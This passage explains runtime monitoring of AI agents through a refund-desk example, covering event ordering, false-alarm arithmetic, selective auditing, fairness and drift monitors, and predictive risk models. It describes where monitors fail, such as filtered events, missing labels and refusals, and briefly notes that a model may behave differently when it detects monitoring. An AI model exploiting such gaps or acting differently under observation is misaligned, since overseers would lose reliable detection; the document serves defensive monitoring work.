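Events don't always arrive in the order they happened. Suppose the supervisor approves a refund at 10:00:01 and the agent pays at 10:00:03, but a slow connection delivers the approval at 10:00:05. A monitor that goes by order of arrival will report a violation that never happened. If the agent pays before the approval but the payment notice is late, the approval may arrive first, and the monitor will miss a real violation. The monitor could wait ten seconds and sort the events by timestamp, but this delays detection by another ten seconds and works only if the clocks agree.

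AgenticRV orders events by arrival and relies on a central component to keep them in order. When it detects a gap in delivery, it marks the affected monitor as out of sync, since the monitor's state may be wrong. This rule is sensible for R1 because the missing events might include the approval. The monitor should therefore treat a refund after the gap as undecided until someone has recovered those events.

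A monitor can also fail to return a verdict in time. The company has to decide beforehand whether the action then goes ahead (failing open) or stays blocked (failing closed). In AgenticRV, a verdict that arrives after the deadline cannot change the decision. For a $700 refund, failing closed seems right, because the customer can wait a few minutes for a person to review it.

If no events arrive, the desk may be quiet or the connection may be down. Sending a test event every minute would show which is true.

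A company can also introduce errors by filtering out events on purpose. One requirement in Ferrando's tests allows an agent to make a risky repair to a computer system only if an approval came at most six steps earlier. The monitor counts only the steps it receives. If someone removes routine diagnostic events to save work, an approval from ten steps ago may appear to be only five steps old, and the monitor will accept it.

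### What the verdict guarantees

A sound checker still needs correct labels, and it must receive everything the requirement depends on, in the right order. If both hold, every definite verdict on what has happened is correct.

Ferrando's precise condition on observation is that whenever two histories look the same to the monitor, the correct verdict on the requirement must be the same for both. Otherwise, no monitor with the same observations can be right about both.

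Ferrando ran a small test, with eight requests, of what happens when the condition fails. An agent was allowed to send a report on a computer incident only after an approval for that incident. One monitor checked the approval and another checked the content. With complete information, the monitors blocked the six unsafe requests and released the two safe reports. When Ferrando hid the incident numbers from the approval monitor, it accepted an approval for one incident as approval for another, and one unsafe report went out. When that monitor received no approval events, it blocked both safe reports as well. A monitor for R1 would make the same mistakes if it didn't receive the order numbers or the approvals.

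The guarantee doesn't cover the next step. After step 3 of the refund trace, the verdict on R1 is "undecided" whether the agent is about to wait for the supervisor or to pay.

### The arithmetic of alarms

In practice, some labels are wrong, and when violations are rare, a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a large retailer uses the refund agent for 100,000 conversations a day, 10 of which contain a violation. Its monitor detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless conversations. Each day brings:

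- 10 × 0.90 = 9 true alerts
- 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Fewer than one alert in 100 flags a real violation. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert, checking all of them takes 84 hours a day, which is the work of ten or eleven people. Two reviewers on eight-hour shifts would get through 192 alerts and find, on average, fewer than two of the nine detected violations. The other alerts would stay in the queue, so reviewers would see most of the violations hours or days after the monitor flagged them, if at all.

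Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only one true alert a day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless conversations. That rate has to apply to whole conversations because false alarms at single steps add up.

The retailer has two better options. It can run a second check on every alert, for example with a stronger language model that keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones. It can also narrow the monitor to the conversations where a violation is possible. R1 concerns only refunds over $500, and code can find these in the payment records without error. Suppose 1,000 conversations a day contain such a refund:

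| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all conversations | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check on every alert | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| One check, large refunds only | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| Second check, large refunds only | 8.1 | 0.5 | 94% |

Narrowing the monitor is the better first step for R1 because the monitor still catches every violation it caught before. Narrowing helps less with R2, because if one conversation in five contains a complaint, the monitor still raises about 200 false alarms a day. The retailer also needs a labeller to find the complaints.

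The figures for the second check also assume that its errors are independent of the first check's, but two language models may well misread the same sentence. If the second model let half the false alerts through, 500 would remain.

### Checking only selected events

A company can also use a check that needs little compute to decide where to run one that needs more. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested this by using fixed rules to decide when to run Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rules check each action before the agent takes it. Some match a single risky action, and others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending data out. When a rule matches, the language model reads the recent trace and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three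 suspicious ones.

Zhang and colleagues started with a single broad rule, then had a language model revise the rule set and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed detections and false alarms. They accepted a revision only if it improved a score that rises with detection and falls with false alarms and token use. Providers usually charge for language models by the token, which is a piece of text.

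The test replayed recorded agent runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public collection of workplace tasks. It contained 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs:

| What the language model checks | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the first, broad rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
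| Actions selected by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised rules used 69% fewer tokens but missed some violations. With the same token usage per conversation, a retailer with 100,000 conversations a day would need about 1.5 billion tokens a day instead of 4.8 billion.

Zhang and colleagues examined the ten unsafe runs that only the full check caught. In five, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were clicks in a web browser, which the recordings identified only by a number, so no rule could identify the button the agent had pressed. In the other five, the language model was given the relevant actions but rated them as less serious than they were.

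The false-alarm figures are uncertain, because 5.9% is only four of 68 safe runs. On a separate set of 33 safe runs, the same rules and instructions flagged eight, or 24.2%. The detection rate is also uncertain. The model's provider blocked some requests because the traces contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. Fourteen of the 59 detections depended on these refusals, and without them the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, removing the word "silently" from the task was enough to prevent the refusal. A company that uses a language model as a labeller should test in advance what happens when the model refuses to answer.

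More than half the runs in this test were unsafe, so most alarms were real. The retailer has 10 violations in 100,000 conversations, so the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 7 true alerts and 5,900 false ones there. The monitor would be useful to the retailer only if it were narrowed or followed by another check.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two attacks on groups of agents. Selective checking flagged all 20 attack runs and none of the 20 harmless ones, and it used over 80% fewer tokens than checking everything. Most of the saving came from harmless runs in which the rules rarely fired. They acknowledge that future tests should include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations. At a refund desk, for example, agents pay out money all day, so the rules would fire more often and selective checking would save fewer tokens.

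Checking a random sample of conversations is useful for estimating how common violations are, but it gives little protection, since a monitor that checks 10% of conversations will find only about 10% of the violations. The monitor should sample whole conversations rather than individual steps, because a random tenth of the steps will often include a refund but not the approval that came before it.

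### Problems in practice

The figures from Ferrando and from Zhang and colleagues come from controlled tests, not live services. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collected the problems that practitioners report. Their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), draws on three workshops from spring 2025 and on 87 papers. It records opinions and published findings but does not measure how well monitoring works, and it predates many of the agents now in use.

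Practitioners often find it hard to combine logs from a deployed system, which may run across many machines and services. According to one paper in the review, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all agents at the same moment. At the refund desk, the logs could therefore show an approval and a payment in the wrong order.

A monitor's accuracy is also hard to check because reliable labels for live data often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. Without them, the retailer cannot know that its monitor catches 90% of violations or that its false-alarm rate is 1%. It would have to label a sample by hand before it could do the alarm arithmetic.

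Rao and colleagues also report that human review doesn't keep pace as systems grow, and that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. One participant said that developers have no incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. This affects companies that rent their agents, which may be unable to get the records they need unless the provider has built a way to export them.

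Some activity never reaches the monitor. Participants mentioned employees who have an approved AI tool but use personal accounts for certain questions. Researchers also warn that a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. For R1, the retailer can rely less on the agent's honesty by taking approval records from the supervisor's system and payment records from the payment provider. Ferrando similarly insists that an agent's claim that someone approved an action is not evidence that anyone did.

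The workshops did not settle how often to monitor, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The acceptable detection delay for each requirement suggests how often to check it. If the company has 30 minutes to cancel a refund, the monitor must raise an alarm and a person must act on it within that time. For an unanswered complaint, a check every morning may be enough.

Participants were also unsure who should act when a monitor finds something, and what they should do. The refund company can settle this before switching on the monitor by naming someone to receive R1 alerts and authorizing them to suspend the agent's access to the payment tool.

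## Monitoring rates and drift

R3 requires that refusal rates for two customer groups differ by at most 5 percentage points, so no single refusal can break it. The three-state automaton that monitors R1 can't check R3. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* that finite automata can't check statistical requirements, so the monitor needs counters. Four are enough for R3, one for customers and one for refusals in each group.

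Suppose the agent has served 1,000 customers in each group and refused 12% of group A and 17% of group B. If R3 concerns only these refusals, nothing is uncertain. The gap is exactly 5 points, so R3 is met. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a monitor can track a past rate exactly without any assumptions about the system. Usually, though, the company wants to know the agent's underlying tendency to refuse, and the observed rates depend partly on chance. The 95% interval for the underlying gap is 5 points plus or minus

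1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/1000 + 0.17 × 0.83/1000) ≈ 3.1 points,

or 1.9 to 8.1 points. R3 is satisfied if the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, violated if the whole interval lies beyond, and otherwise undecided. Here it is undecided.

With 10,000 customers per group and the same rates, the interval narrows to 4.0 to 6.0, which still doesn't show whether R3 is violated. Ten times the data makes the interval only about three times narrower. More data does help if the gap is clearly above the limit. With rates of 12% and 19%, the interval is 3.8 to 10.2 at 1,000 per group and 6.0 to 8.0 at 10,000, so the larger sample shows a violation. Unlike a sound verdict on R1, this verdict has a small chance of being wrong and can change if the agent's behaviour changes.

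### Looking more than once

A 95% interval computed once misses the true gap 5% of the time. A monitor recomputes the interval as customers arrive, and each new interval can also miss it. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that testing accumulating data five times at the 5% level raises the probability of a false alarm to about 14%, and testing it ten times raises it to about 19%. The probability rises more slowly than it would with independent tests, because successive tests share most of their data, but with enough tests a false alarm becomes almost certain.

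Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this with simulated yes-or-no data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They used an ordinary lower bound that should exceed the true rate in only 10% of cases. The bound stayed within that limit when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as the data came in, the share of runs in which it had exceeded the true rate at least once soon passed 10%.

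Cano and colleagues call a monitor pointwise sound if each of its intervals is correct with high probability, and uniformly sound if all of them are correct together with high probability. A monitor that is only pointwise sound will almost surely produce an incorrect interval if it runs forever. This doesn't matter much for a quarterly audit, but an alarm that can go off at any moment needs the uniform guarantee.

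One way to control false alarms across repeated looks is to divide the permitted error among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider a rule that gives look number i a share of 6/(π²i²), so that the shares add up to one. With a total of 5%, the first look gets 3.0%, the tenth gets 0.03% and the fifty-second gets about 0.001%. The rule needs more data than necessary because it doesn't account for the overlap between looks. In their simulation, a method derived from betting gave tighter bounds at every sample size they considered.

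### Betting against the requirement

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that R3 is false. Customers arrive in pairs, one from each group. Let dₜ be 1 if the agent refuses only the group B customer in pair t, −1 if it refuses only the group A customer, and 0 if it treats both alike. If group B's refusal rate is at most 5 points higher, the average of dₜ is at most 0.05. The gambler's wealth changes as follows:

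Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(dₜ − 0.05)).

The number λ is the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing the pair. With λ = 0.2, five pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Refused | dₜ | Wealth multiplied by | New wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0 | 0.99 | $0.99 |
| 2 | Only B | 1 | 1.19 | $1.18 |
| 3 | Only A | −1 | 0.79 | $0.93 |
| 4 | Only B | 1 | 1.19 | $1.11 |
| 5 | Both | 0 | 0.99 | $1.10 |

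If R3 holds, the expected multiplier is never above 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. If the company raises an alarm at $20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, whether it checks after every pair or once a month. To detect a gap in either direction, it can run a second test with the groups swapped and raise both thresholds to $40.

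The stake affects how quickly the test detects a violation. If the true refusal rates are 12% and 22%, a stake of 0.2 turns the starting dollar into $20 after roughly 670 pairs. If they are 12% and 19%, R3 is still broken, but a stake of 0.2 is too large and loses money in the long run. A stake of 0.08 would reach $20 after about 3,900 pairs. The company doesn't know the gap in advance, so it can split the starting dollar among several stakes or adjust the stake using earlier pairs, and the guarantee holds either way.

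The gambler can also bet against gaps other than 5 points. The company can run one such test for every possible gap and discard each gap whose test has reached $20. The gaps that remain after each pair form a range of plausible values. These ranges make up a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, in this case, a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true gap. The company can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and use the latest interval.

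The price is a wider interval. The last column below comes from a common approximate construction, tuned to be narrowest, relative to an ordinary interval, at 1,000 customers per group:

| Customers per group | Interval for a single look | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9 to 8.1 points | 0.2 to 9.8 points |
| 10,000 | 4.0 to 6.0 points | 3.4 to 6.6 points |

With 1,000 customers per group, the company would need about 2.4 times as many to make the confidence sequence as narrow as the ordinary interval. A company that needs a figure only once a year should therefore use the ordinary interval.

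The same kind of guarantee now exists for other monitoring problems. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) presents a method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm when checking a certificate, which is a mathematical argument that a system will meet a requirement over time. A supermartingale is a quantity that isn't expected to rise, like the gambler's wealth when R3 holds. The paper tests its method on control tasks, for which such certificates exist, but nobody has one for a refund agent.

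### Fairness monitors and their assumptions

The company has to choose which rate to monitor before it chooses a monitor. R3 compares all customers in the two groups, which is called demographic parity. The company could instead compare only customers who were entitled to a refund, which is called equal opportunity. The same log can pass one test and fail the other. A similar disagreement arose in the United States over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positive rates, while the developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues examine both claims with a monitoring system called AVOIR, and the result depends on which definition of fairness AVOIR checks.

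*Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement* introduces AVOIR, which aims to reduce the number of observations needed to check a probabilistic claim about a black-box model's fairness. AVOIR automatically derives the probabilistic guarantees for a wide range of measures, and in case studies on three datasets it helped detect and locate violations. Its measures describe a single decision function, so the company should restart the count of observations when the provider replaces the model.

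Henzinger and colleagues' 2025 monitor assumes that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. These probabilities can be unknown but must stay fixed. After each event, the monitor returns an interval for the chosen fairness measure that is either pointwise or uniformly sound. In tests on bank lending and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

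If part of the state is hidden, such as an applicant's credit score, the monitor needs stronger assumptions. The monitor in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) requires that the system has run long enough to settle into a stable pattern, and that the assessor knows a limit on how long the effects of the system's starting state last. The company would struggle to justify such a limit for a rented language model.

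A system can also be fair on average but unfair in every run. Suppose the provider randomly assigns each client company one of two model versions and never changes it. One version refuses group A 8 points more often than group B, and the other does the reverse. The gap averaged over the assignment is zero, but every company has an agent that breaks R3. Henzinger and colleagues make this argument with two biased coins, and therefore define fairness by what happens in the observed run.

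Decisions can also change the people who later apply. If group B customers hear that the agent refuses them, those with weak claims may stop writing, and the gap may shrink without any change in the agent. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors for systems and populations that change in this way. It suggests that trusted third parties could run the monitors, since they don't depend on the system's inner workings. But they are only pointwise sound, so they don't control the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

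Predictions about the long run require some assumption about change. Cano and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands on tails until some unknown toss and on heads every time after that. An observer who has seen only tails, however many, can't tell whether the long-run share of heads will be zero or one. Similarly, an agent that has met R3 for a year could start violating it tomorrow.

### Detecting harmful changes

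Podkopaev and Ramdas's method monitors a system's error rate, or any other loss with a fixed minimum and maximum. It computes an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower bound on the average error rate since. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if the upper bound is 10% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off once the developer can be confident that the average error rate since deployment is above 15%.

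The method needs the correct answers for at least some live cases and assumes that cases are independent, though their distribution may drift. Under these conditions, it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It also ignores harmless changes. In a test of several distortions on handwritten digits, only shifting the image consistently raised the error rate enough to cause alarms.

But an average over the whole period responds slowly to sudden changes. Suppose the refund agent has a gap of 2 points for its first 10,000 pairs of customers, and then a faulty update raises the gap to 10. The average gap passes 5 points only after another 6,000 pairs, and the lower bound passes 5 even later.

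A sliding window solves this by discarding old data. *FairMon* (2026) lets users write fairness requirements over such windows, for example the last 60 seconds, with a trigger that reports violations. A short window detects changes quickly but gives imprecise estimates. At the refusal rates above, a window of 1,000 customers per group gives an interval no narrower than plus or minus 3.1 points, however long the monitor runs. Checking the window repeatedly also brings back the problem of repeated looks.

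Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them succeeds. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time until the first one. With tests at the 5% level, that minimum is only 20 steps. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 pairs, each gambler would have to reach $10,000 instead of $20. Because wealth grows exponentially, detection would take only about three times as long with refusal rates of 12% and 22%, at about 2,100 pairs instead of 670.

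*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected detection delay is shorter when the average loss increases more.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to detect a different kind of change. It measures the system's error on each new case and ranks that error among those on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and a gambler can't expect to profit by betting on the next one, so large winnings are a sign of change. When the mix of inputs changes mildly, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, which avoids many unnecessary alarms.

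Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test on datasets about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, with a 1% limit on false alarms. After the relation between inputs and correct answers changed, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 537 to 803 for the sequential test. However, WATCH can also respond to changes that make the system more accurate, while the sequential test tests only for increases in error. Podkopaev and Ramdas had already criticized earlier methods of WATCH's type for this.

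The first four versions of the WATCH paper also omitted a condition that a central theorem needs: once the set of earlier cases is known, their order must not affect the next case. At a refund desk, this condition could fail if customers copy whichever story most recently got a refund. The corrected version includes a three-observation counterexample to the original theorem and reports that the experiments are unaffected.

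### Labels that arrive late or never

The agent's message shows immediately whether it refused a refund, so monitoring R3 requires only a reliable labeller. A requirement on *wrongful* refusals is harder to monitor, because the company may learn that a customer was entitled to a refund only after an inspection or an appeal. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows labels to arrive in delayed batches, but if appeals take six weeks, an alarm reflects the agent's behaviour six weeks earlier.

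Labels from appeals can also be misleading, since some customers never appeal. If group B appeals less often, the records will understate its share of wrongful refusals, and collecting more appeals won't correct this. The company should have people review a random sample of all refusals, including uncontested ones.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small sample of this kind with labels from another model. Suppose the model finds wrongful refusals in 6% of all conversations. In the hand-checked sample, it finds 5% and people find 8%. The model's rate is 3 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all conversations is 9%. The estimate is right on average, however bad the model is, as long as the hand-checked cases are representative. A better model makes it more precise.

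In one experiment, researchers monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method that combined true labels with unlabelled answers raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. The gain was modest, and the default setting allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, which most companies would find too high. In a similar test on images, a monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm, even though the error rate passed the limit.

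*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, reports that companies without true labels track changes in the inputs or outputs instead. The review distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose the company extends its warranty from two years to three, but the agent still refuses claims in the third year. Many of its refusals are now wrong, but customers may send the same messages and get the same answers as before, so a monitor of inputs and outputs would detect nothing.

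### Outputs that depend on one another

A customer the agent refuses may try again four times and get five refusals. Counting these as five independent decisions makes the sample look larger than it is. If group B customers try again more often, counting this way also exaggerates their refusal rate. The company can avoid both problems by counting each customer once, using the final decision.

Other dependence is harder to remove. An agent with a memory of past cases may refuse a claim because it refused a similar one an hour earlier, and a broken connection to the order database may cause refusals all afternoon. The betting test allows dependence between pairs as long as the expected gap for the next pair, given everything so far, is at most 5 points. A bad afternoon can break this condition even if the gap over the whole quarter is only 2 points. An alarm that afternoon would be correct,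 even though the quarterly gap is within the limit. If R3 applies to quarterly averages, the company needs a test designed for averages. With strong dependence, it may have to treat a whole day as one observation.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm on R3 shows that the measured gap is probably too large, but not why. Suppose the agent refuses 5% of in-warranty claims and 45% of out-of-warranty claims in both groups. If 17.5% of group A's claims and 30% of group B's claims are out of warranty, the refusal rates are 12% and 17%. If group B's out-of-warranty share then rises to 40%, its refusal rate rises to 21%. The gap grows from 5 points to 9, although the agent treats every claim as it did before.

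The agent still violates R3 as written, so this isn't a false alarm. Comparing the groups separately for valid and expired warranties would show that the agent treats both groups the same within each type of claim. The company then has to decide whether R3 should allow for differences in warranty status. It might decide against this if, for example, group B's warranties expire more often because the agent answers that group's claims late.

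An unannounced model update can trigger the same alarm. To detect one, the company can send the agent the same invented complaints every day, in a copy of the system that can't pay out real money. Because the complaints stay the same, a lasting change in the refusal rate has to come from the system. Including pairs of complaints that differ only in the customer's name also shows whether the name affects refusals. Since language models sample their answers, the company needs to run each complaint several times and use a statistical test that accounts for checking the results repeatedly.

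Together with a record of the claims and a hand-checked sample of labels, the invented complaints help to separate three causes:

| Cause of the larger gap | Mix of real claims | Refusals of invented complaints | Hand-checked labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers bring different claims | Changes | Stay the same | Match the labeller |
| Someone changes the agent | Stays the same | Usually change | Match the labeller |
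| The labeller makes more errors in one group | Stays the same | Stay the same | Differ from the labeller |

Several causes can occur together, and an update may affect only types of claims that the invented complaints don't cover. The company also can't tell from these complaints who changed the agent. It can check its own records for new instructions or tools, but only the provider can confirm that it replaced the model.

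WATCH does part of this diagnosis automatically by running a second monitor on the inputs alone. It attributes the problem to a severe change in the inputs if both monitors raise an alarm, and to concept drift if only the main monitor does. This assumes that the system itself has stayed the same. A silent update also changes the errors without changing the inputs, so WATCH would misclassify it as concept drift. The company might then look for a change in its customers' claims instead of asking its provider about an update.

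## Predicting violations

A rate monitor such as the one for R3 describes many customers at once. A predictive monitor deals with a single conversation and estimates how likely the agent is to break a requirement in the next few steps. For a trace h and a horizon of k steps, Alamdari and colleagues define this estimate as

f̂ₖ(h) = Pr(at least one of the verdicts on h, on h plus the next pair, …, on h plus the next k pairs is "violated").

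For R1 on the refund trace, this probability is 1 from step 4 onward, because the verdict on the current trace counts too. No finite trace can violate R2, so its probability is always 0, and a company that wants a forecast has to use R2′ with its five-step limit. The definition also covers other patterns of verdicts. For example, a monitor could estimate the probability that the verdict on "the agent eventually answers this complaint" becomes "satisfied" within k steps.

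These probabilities depend on the agent's future inputs as well as on the agent itself. Whether it pays too early may depend on what the customer writes next and how quickly the supervisor replies, so every forecast needs some assumption about those inputs.

### Sampling continuations

A monitor can forecast violations by sampling. It runs n copies of the agent for k steps from the current state and returns the fraction that violate the requirement. The assessor needs query access to the agent and a way to restart it from that state without real-world effects.

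If the copies behave just like the live agent and the labels are correct, the estimate is right on average. With few samples it can still be far off:

| Samples | Gap between possible estimates | Chance of missing a 10% risk | Chance of missing a 1% risk | Risk still plausible after no violations (95% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 59% | 95% | 45% |
| 30 | 3.3 points | 4% | 74% | 9.5% |
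| 300 | 0.3 points | almost 0 | 5% | 1.0% |

Five samples can only give risk estimates of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. If there is a 10% risk of violation, five samples will include no violations 59% of the time, because 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the risk is 1%, the monitor needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one violation, because n must satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Alamdari and colleagues do not state how many continuations their predictor drew. A separate part of their system, which replaces risky outputs, drew five.

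A forecast from 300 copies over three steps takes 900 calls to the language model, and the labeller must then label all 900 simulated steps. The refund company could reduce this work by sampling only while a request for approval is open. Labelling errors also badly distort estimates of small risks. If the labeller wrongly reports a large refund in 1% of simulated steps, the three-step forecast for a harmless agent is about 3%.

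Alamdari and colleagues used a horizon of three steps in their experiments and assumed that no new outside inputs arrive in that time, so the simulated agent continues on empty inputs. This assumption suits a model that writes a long text by itself better than it suits an agent at a refund desk. In a forecast made after step 3, the supervisor never replies, so a copy that waits at steps 4 and 5 and pays at step 6 counts as a violation, although the live agent would have had approval by then. The forecast can also underestimate risk, because it leaves out the angry message that might push the agent into paying. A copy that looks up an order never receives the record. The company could have a second language model play the customer and the supervisor, but the forecast would then depend on how realistically it plays them.

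The copies in these experiments also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while the live agent acted at 0.2. A higher temperature makes a language model's outputs more varied, which can reveal a rare violation sooner and is therefore useful for a warning. But the share of violating samples then no longer estimates the live agent's risk.

Alamdari and colleagues also suggest asking a language model directly how likely a violation is. This takes only one call to the model, but they did not test it. When the model gives a 10% chance of a violation, there is no guarantee that violations follow about 10% of the time, so the company would have to check the forecasts against its own records.

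### A Markov chain learned from past traces

The company's log already contains thousands of real continuations, complete with real customers and supervisors. A Markov chain condenses them into a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to each other one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, a paper for the October 2026 conference on Automated Software Engineering, use such chains to monitor agents. Their program, ProbGuard, works as follows:

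1. An expert chooses the facts that matter for safety. Each possible combination of their truth values is a state.
2. The program counts how often each state followed each other state in past traces and turns the counts into probabilities.
3. From these it computes, for every state, the probability of never reaching an unsafe one.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the current state and raises an alarm if the probability of staying safe is below a threshold.

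Their main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. In the traces, the robot turned the stove on next in 31 of the 184 times it was in the kitchen with the stove off, so that transition has a probability of 16.85%. Suppose the robot is cooking when it gets a request to fetch a parcel from the porch, and it plans to leave with the stove on. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, the probability of staying safe is then 86%. If the threshold is 90%, ProbGuard adds a warning to the robot's prompt with the rule, the current state and the predicted risk. The robot can still leave, but the warning may lead it to switch off the stove first.

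For R1, suppose the refund company's log contains 1,000 steps at which a request for approval was open. At the next step, the request was still open 600 times, the supervisor had approved 380 times, and the agent had paid without approval 20 times. The risk x from this state satisfies

x = 0.02 × 1 + 0.38 × 0 + 0.60 × x,

because R1 is broken after an early payment, safe after an approval, and otherwise back where it was. So x = 5%. That is the risk of *ever* breaking R1, which ProbGuard computes by default. With a horizon of one step the risk is 2%, and with three steps it is 3.9%. A horizon becomes essential if the agent never stops and can reach the unsafe state from everywhere, since the risk of ever reaching it is then 100%.

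Predicting whether a deadline will be missed requires tracking the time left. For the rule that a car must move off within 10 seconds of a green light, Wang and colleagues combine the chain with a small automaton that counts down the remaining time, so each state records both the traffic situation and the time left. One could combine the automaton for R2′ with a chain in the same way.

This method needs only stored traces and a labeller. Live forecasts are fast because the program can compute the risk of every state in advance. In the household tests, a look-up took 5 to 28 milliseconds with up to 16 states and less than 50 milliseconds with 32. The code that turns raw data into states took 200 to 250 lines per application. However, each additional fact can double the number of states, so ten facts allow 1,024.

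### Errors in a learned chain

A chain makes the same forecast for every conversation in the same state. Suppose a tenth of the customers waiting for approval have threatened to sue, and the agent pays too early at 11% of steps with them and at 1% with everyone else. The chain forecasts the average, 2%, for both groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that states that omit relevant history bias the estimates. Adding "has threatened to sue" as a fact would fix this case, but someone must first suspect that the threat matters.

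Rare violations are a separate problem, because plain counting gives an unapproved refund a probability of zero if no past trace contains one. ProbGuard can avoid this by adding one imaginary observation to every logically possible transition. Suppose the log contains only 20 steps with an open request, 12 followed by more waiting and 8 by an approval. The counts become 13 for waiting, 9 for approval and 1 for an unapproved refund, so the risk of ever breaking R1 is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. That figure comes entirely from the added observations, because the log contains no violations.

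Wang and colleagues calculate how many traces are enough to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In their driving tests, 185 to 1,016 traces are enough if the guarantee covers only the requirement being monitored. The lower figure matches Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for estimated proportions, which gives ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 185. In the household tests, a guarantee that covers all requirements of the supported kind at once takes 530 to 100,000 traces.

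The stronger guarantee cannot be achieved in the driving tests. A car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of control cycles, and the other transitions have probabilities below 0.001%. If a state moves to danger with a probability of 0.001% and to safety with the same probability, the risk of eventually reaching danger is 50%. Doubling the probability of moving to danger adds only 0.001 percentage points to it but raises the risk to 67%. Wang and colleagues measure this amplification as a factor of up to 481 in the household tests and 10 to 100 million in the driving tests.

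The guarantee also assumes that the chosen states determine what happens next. An error of 10 points is much too large for R1, where a forecast of 5% could mean a true risk of 15%. By Hoeffding's inequality, reducing the error to 1 point takes about 18,400 traces.

### ProbGuard in tests

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 traces, deliberately fewer than their bounds require, so the guarantee does not apply to any of the following results.

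The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios, the car broke a traffic rule or crashed, and ProbGuard raised an alarm beforehand in all of them. The warning times below are averages for single scenarios:

| Alarm if the chance of staying safe is below | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | Safe runs flagged |
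|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

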